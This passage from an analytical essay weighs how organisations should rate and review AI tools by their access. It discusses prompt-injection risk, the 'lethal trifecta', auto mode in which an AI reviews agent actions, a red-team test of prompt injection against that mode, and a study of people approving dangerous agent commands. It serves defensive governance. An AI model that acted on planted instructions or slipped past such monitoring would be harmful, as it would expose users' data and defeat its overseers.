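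Default settings are also easy to miss. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports that from 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. If a company had put Claude Code in a low tier because a person approved each step, that reason could have stopped being true that day unless the company had set the mode itself.

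The Office of Management and Budget's M-25-21 defines such cases well. A "significant modification" is an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context in which people use it, that meaningfully alters its impact and makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. Connecting the dental firm's assistant to the records of 300 clinics would surely qualify, even though nobody had changed the software.

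The memorandum requires reassessment only for high-impact AI, so the definition does little to get other tools reassessed. An agency's chief AI officer may decide at any time that another tool has become high-impact, but somebody has to notice the change first. The definition also requires someone to judge whether the impact has changed, which is hard without a fresh assessment. A fixed trigger, such as any new connection, removes the need for that judgement but catches many trivial changes. An organisation could combine the two by repeating the four questions after every listed change and ordering a full review only if an answer gets worse.

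This would have helped with the Vienna bank's coding agent, whose four connections each looked harmless. The first connection, to the support inbox, would have given the agent all three of Meta's properties, because the inbox contains outsiders' text and customers' private data, and the agent could already change code. Willison's narrower test would have flagged the agent by the fourth connection at the latest, when it gained a website to post on.

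### The cost of calling more tools risky

An access-based scheme would require review of more tools, and the extra work could make reviewers less effective. BCG argues that low-risk requests already take attention away from risky ones. It suggests that, outside its fast route, up to 20% of requests could have a quick check lasting days and 5% to 15% would need specialists, but it gives no data for these shares.

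The burden depends on what a higher rating leads to. The hypothetical company with 400 requests a year spent 2,300 hours on 300 one-hour reviews and 100 full reviews of 20 hours each. If access ratings moved 60 of the fast requests to full review, the total would rise by about 50%, to 3,440 hours.

Suppose instead that the four questions add 15 minutes to each fast review, and that the 60 tools with worrying answers get a three-hour check of their permissions. That adds 255 hours. If each of the 300 tools also changes four times a year and each change requires a 15-minute recheck, that adds another 300 hours. Together, these additions raise the total by 24%, to 2,855 hours. The increase is much smaller than under the first option, even though it includes repeat checks that the first option lacks.

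Standard access limits could reduce the work further. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to streamline approvals, where possible, for closely related uses with similar risks. A company could similarly approve one set of access limits, such as a single project with no network and no credentials, and accept any code assistant that stays within them.

BCG's scheme is also more compatible with access ratings than its fast route suggests. Its example of a use that most companies should prohibit is an agent that changes customers' accounts without human approval, using a newly adopted model and outside data. BCG objects to what that agent can do and what it reads. The meeting summariser on BCG's fast route only drafts emails for the organiser to send. If an update let it send them itself, it would be much closer to the prohibited example. BCG wants companies to inventory even the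 tools in the fastest tier, so a company would at least know that it had the summariser.

Staff might also avoid slow reviews by using unapproved tools. BCG says teams already do this, and OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. Both claims are plausible, but BCG sells advice and OpenAI sells agents, and neither reports how many people switch when reviews get slower. This risk is a good reason to keep reviews short, but its size is too uncertain to justify leaving out questions about access.

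Another drawback, with better evidence behind it, is that people approve too much when a tool asks too often. Willison describes a study Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same actions.

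Anthropic makes the product, and people may be more careful with their own employer's systems than in a paid test. Even so, the result is a serious problem for any scheme that responds to a high rating with more approval requests. It also weakens the case for Meta's rule, which relies on human approval when an agent has all three properties, and for company templates that put a tool in the lowest tier because a person decides. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. Limiting requests to those actions might make people read them, though the study didn't test this.

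Automatic checks may eventually replace much of this approval. Anthropic also commissioned the outside company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Anthropic models. If the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and real attackers can invent new ones. Willison welcomed auto mode as better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation. He concluded that he would work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

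### Limits on access without a new label

Willison's conclusion leads to the most persuasive objection, that organisations should limit access directly rather than spend time arguing about labels. Labelling an agent doesn't stop an attacker from stealing its credentials, but withholding those credentials does. Okta's restriction on the stolen Drift token worked even though nobody had classified Drift. The six cyber agencies also want organisations to handle AI security within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, which suggests access is a job for the security team and not the AI committee.

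OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, available since June 2026, is one such limit. It restricts the outside requests that ChatGPT can make, so a planted instruction has fewer ways to send data out. It doesn't stop the instruction from reaching the model or making an answer wrong. Willison approves of it because its restrictions don't depend on an AI's judgement. But OpenAI's head of security says it isn't meant for everyone, since it makes the product less useful. Somebody therefore has to decide who needs it, which amounts to classifying by access.

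If a limit barely interferes with work, a company can apply it to every tool without rating the tools first. For example, the agencies recommend replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when a job is complete, and a company could do this for all its agents. Ratings become useful when a limit would disrupt work too much to impose on every tool.

OpenAI's guide distinguishes what an agent can reach from its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible with controls in place. In one example, an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies needs approval before it sends anything. This limits one kind of harm, but the agent has still read the sensitive records and might disclose them another way. A committee that rated only the agent's reach would ignore the company's controls, but if it rated only the remaining harm, it would have to trust that they work. OpenAI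 advises companies to test controls under realistic conditions, including with malicious text.

Rating a tool by its access also requires knowing what it can access, and organisations often don't. The manager who requests a summariser can't list the 100,000 files she is able to open, and the bank's team gave an honest but wrong answer about customer data. Adding questions to the form would produce more such mistakes. The systems that issue logins and tokens hold much better records, so a security team could take the first two answers from there and ask the manager only about outsiders' text and where the output goes. Those records would show that the coding agent holds a database credential, but somebody would have to search the files to find a password forgotten in a settings file.
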